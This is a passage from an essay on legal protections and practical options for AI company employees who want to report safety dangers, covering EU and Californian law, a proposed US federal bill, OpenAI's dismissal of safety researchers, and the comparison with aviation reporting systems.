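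EU protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* gives the text that extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to the Act, though some member states may be slow to put the change into effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and lets them report to an authority without telling their employer. It also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authority has failed to act. An engineer in Paris or Dublin could rely on these rules, but one in San Francisco would struggle to enforce them against a Californian employer.

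### Washington's unfinished law

SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. LawAI doubts that the term covers members of Congress and finds that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are for companies. If the engineer called one of these agencies, she might well reach an official who understood the problem but had no procedure for handling it.

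Federal whistleblower law offers AI company employees little protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the general statute covers only government employees, and that private-sector protections are usually tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal courts have interpreted that phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The engineer would still have to reasonably believe that the model was dangerous, but she would not have to estimate how many people it could harm.

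Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with back pay and damages, according to Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups and said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures.

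The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment offered nearly identical protections and extended them to contractors. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals before a vote.

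The Justice Department pays rewards to some people who report corporate crime, but the engineer would not qualify because there is no crime to report. A similar reward for reporting AI dangers would help offset the loss of equity. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written by a law firm for its corporate clients, warns that large awards may make it harder for companies to encourage internal reports. The department's programme also gives companies credit only for misconduct it doesn't yet know about, so company and employee each have a reason to report first, which seems better for the public than both staying silent.

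### Outside experts, and three dismissals

Before reporting anything, the engineer could ask a lawyer, who would have to keep the conversation confidential. She could also contact AIWI through encrypted messages. Both can help her work out which recipient the law covers and how to describe the danger without revealing company secrets unnecessarily, but neither can examine the model or delay its release.

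An expert organisation that already works with the company, such as METR, could judge an employee's evidence better. But METR is neither a government authority nor a manager, so SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who confides in it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this lack of protection matters.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of the month. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and later described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.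 In another statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting work and its IT staff had failed to remove it when asked. In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

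*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) treats the case as proof that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. All three help AI whistleblowers. They may be right, but outsiders cannot tell from the public statements, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who also raises inconvenient concerns.

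Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who now wants to talk candidly to an outside evaluator has to guess what the company would treat as mishandling information. A written agreement could settle this in advance by listing what staff may share with the evaluator and forbidding discipline for sharing it.

In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation. SB 53 addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof, but only for employees whose concerns fit the law's categories. A launch that might harm children one at a time would probably not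 meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

### Going to the press

Journalists seem to be a common choice. AIWI has documented six people from frontier AI and large technology companies who spoke under their own names, and 16 cases of insiders who raised concerns anonymously. It found that anonymous disclosure through journalists had far outpaced public disclosure over the past year. These figures exclude concerns that stayed inside a company, so they cannot show that employees prefer the press to an internal channel.

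The press can get lawmakers' attention faster than any official channel. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported calls in Congress to "act with urgency". *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he was due to testify in October to the city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

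Someone can give a general warning about where AI is heading without revealing a company secret, but the engineer's warning concerns one model and one patch. Few readers could judge it without the test logs, and she would probably breach her contract by giving those to a journalist. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even of an imminent danger. A news story could also teach other people how to switch off the monitor. Going to the press makes most sense for her after the recipients who can act on the logs have refused to do so.

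### How far the comparison with pilots goes

People who want an ASRS for AI often have employees like her in mind, but she lacks most of what makes ASRS work for pilots.

A waiver like the pilots' would not help the engineer, who has made no error and faces a penalty only if she reports. That penalty would come from her employer, and no regulator can waive it as the FAA waived its own. The closest equivalent would be a quick and reliable way to get her job and equity back.

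Removing a name also protects a pilot much better than it protects the engineer. Many pilots might miss an altitude in the same week. But if the engineer was the only one on a small team who objected to the patch in a meeting, her manager will know who wrote the report even if she leaves her name off. LawAI adds that a company could make identification easier by opening its anonymous channel only to covered employees. An outside body could disguise her report by combining it with similar ones from other companies, but that would take time, and the release is two weeks away.

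Reporting can also put an employee's equity at risk. If she would lose $2 million in equity on dismissal, and thinks that reporting carries a 5% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $100,000, before counting her salary or the risk that other AI companies refuse to hire her. No bonus for speaking up comes close to that. A pilot may lose as much if she loses her licence, but filing a report makes that less likely.

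The comparison does hold for engineers' own mistakes and for many near misses in which nobody is at fault. In those cases the company usually wants the information too. The NHS guardians are a closer model for an employee who thinks her managers are wrong, since staff bring them concerns about the organisation that employs both staff and guardians. That model is limited, though, because the organisation still decides what to do about those concerns.

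### Should she have to tell the company first?

Some companies would like employees to report internally before going to anyone else, and there are good reasons to do so. A manager may know something about the patch that the employee doesn't, only the company can change the model before release, and an outside agency might need weeks to understand the logs. *Call on AI Companies* predicts that employees will raise most risks internally first anyway, and concludes that internal channels deserve more attention.

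A legal duty to report internally first would remove protection from an employee who had good reason to skip that step, such as one whose concern was about the person running the channel. It would also give the company time to identify her, restrict her access to the logs or release the model. SEC figures suggest that the duty would add little, since 83% of the current and former employees who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally. It would mainly affect people like the other 17%, who may include those with the most to fear.

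AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues as a reason not to report internally first. In that research, internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. But if most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting is no riskier than going to a regulator. The figure does show that a law protecting only reports to the government would leave out most of the people who need protection.

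California and the EU both let employees choose whom to tell first, which seems right. A company that wants to hear first can encourage that by answering quickly and showing employees what happened to earlier reports. The engineer could get legal advice tonight, raise her concern with her manager in writing tomorrow, and go to the board and the attorney general by the end of the week if the release date has not moved.
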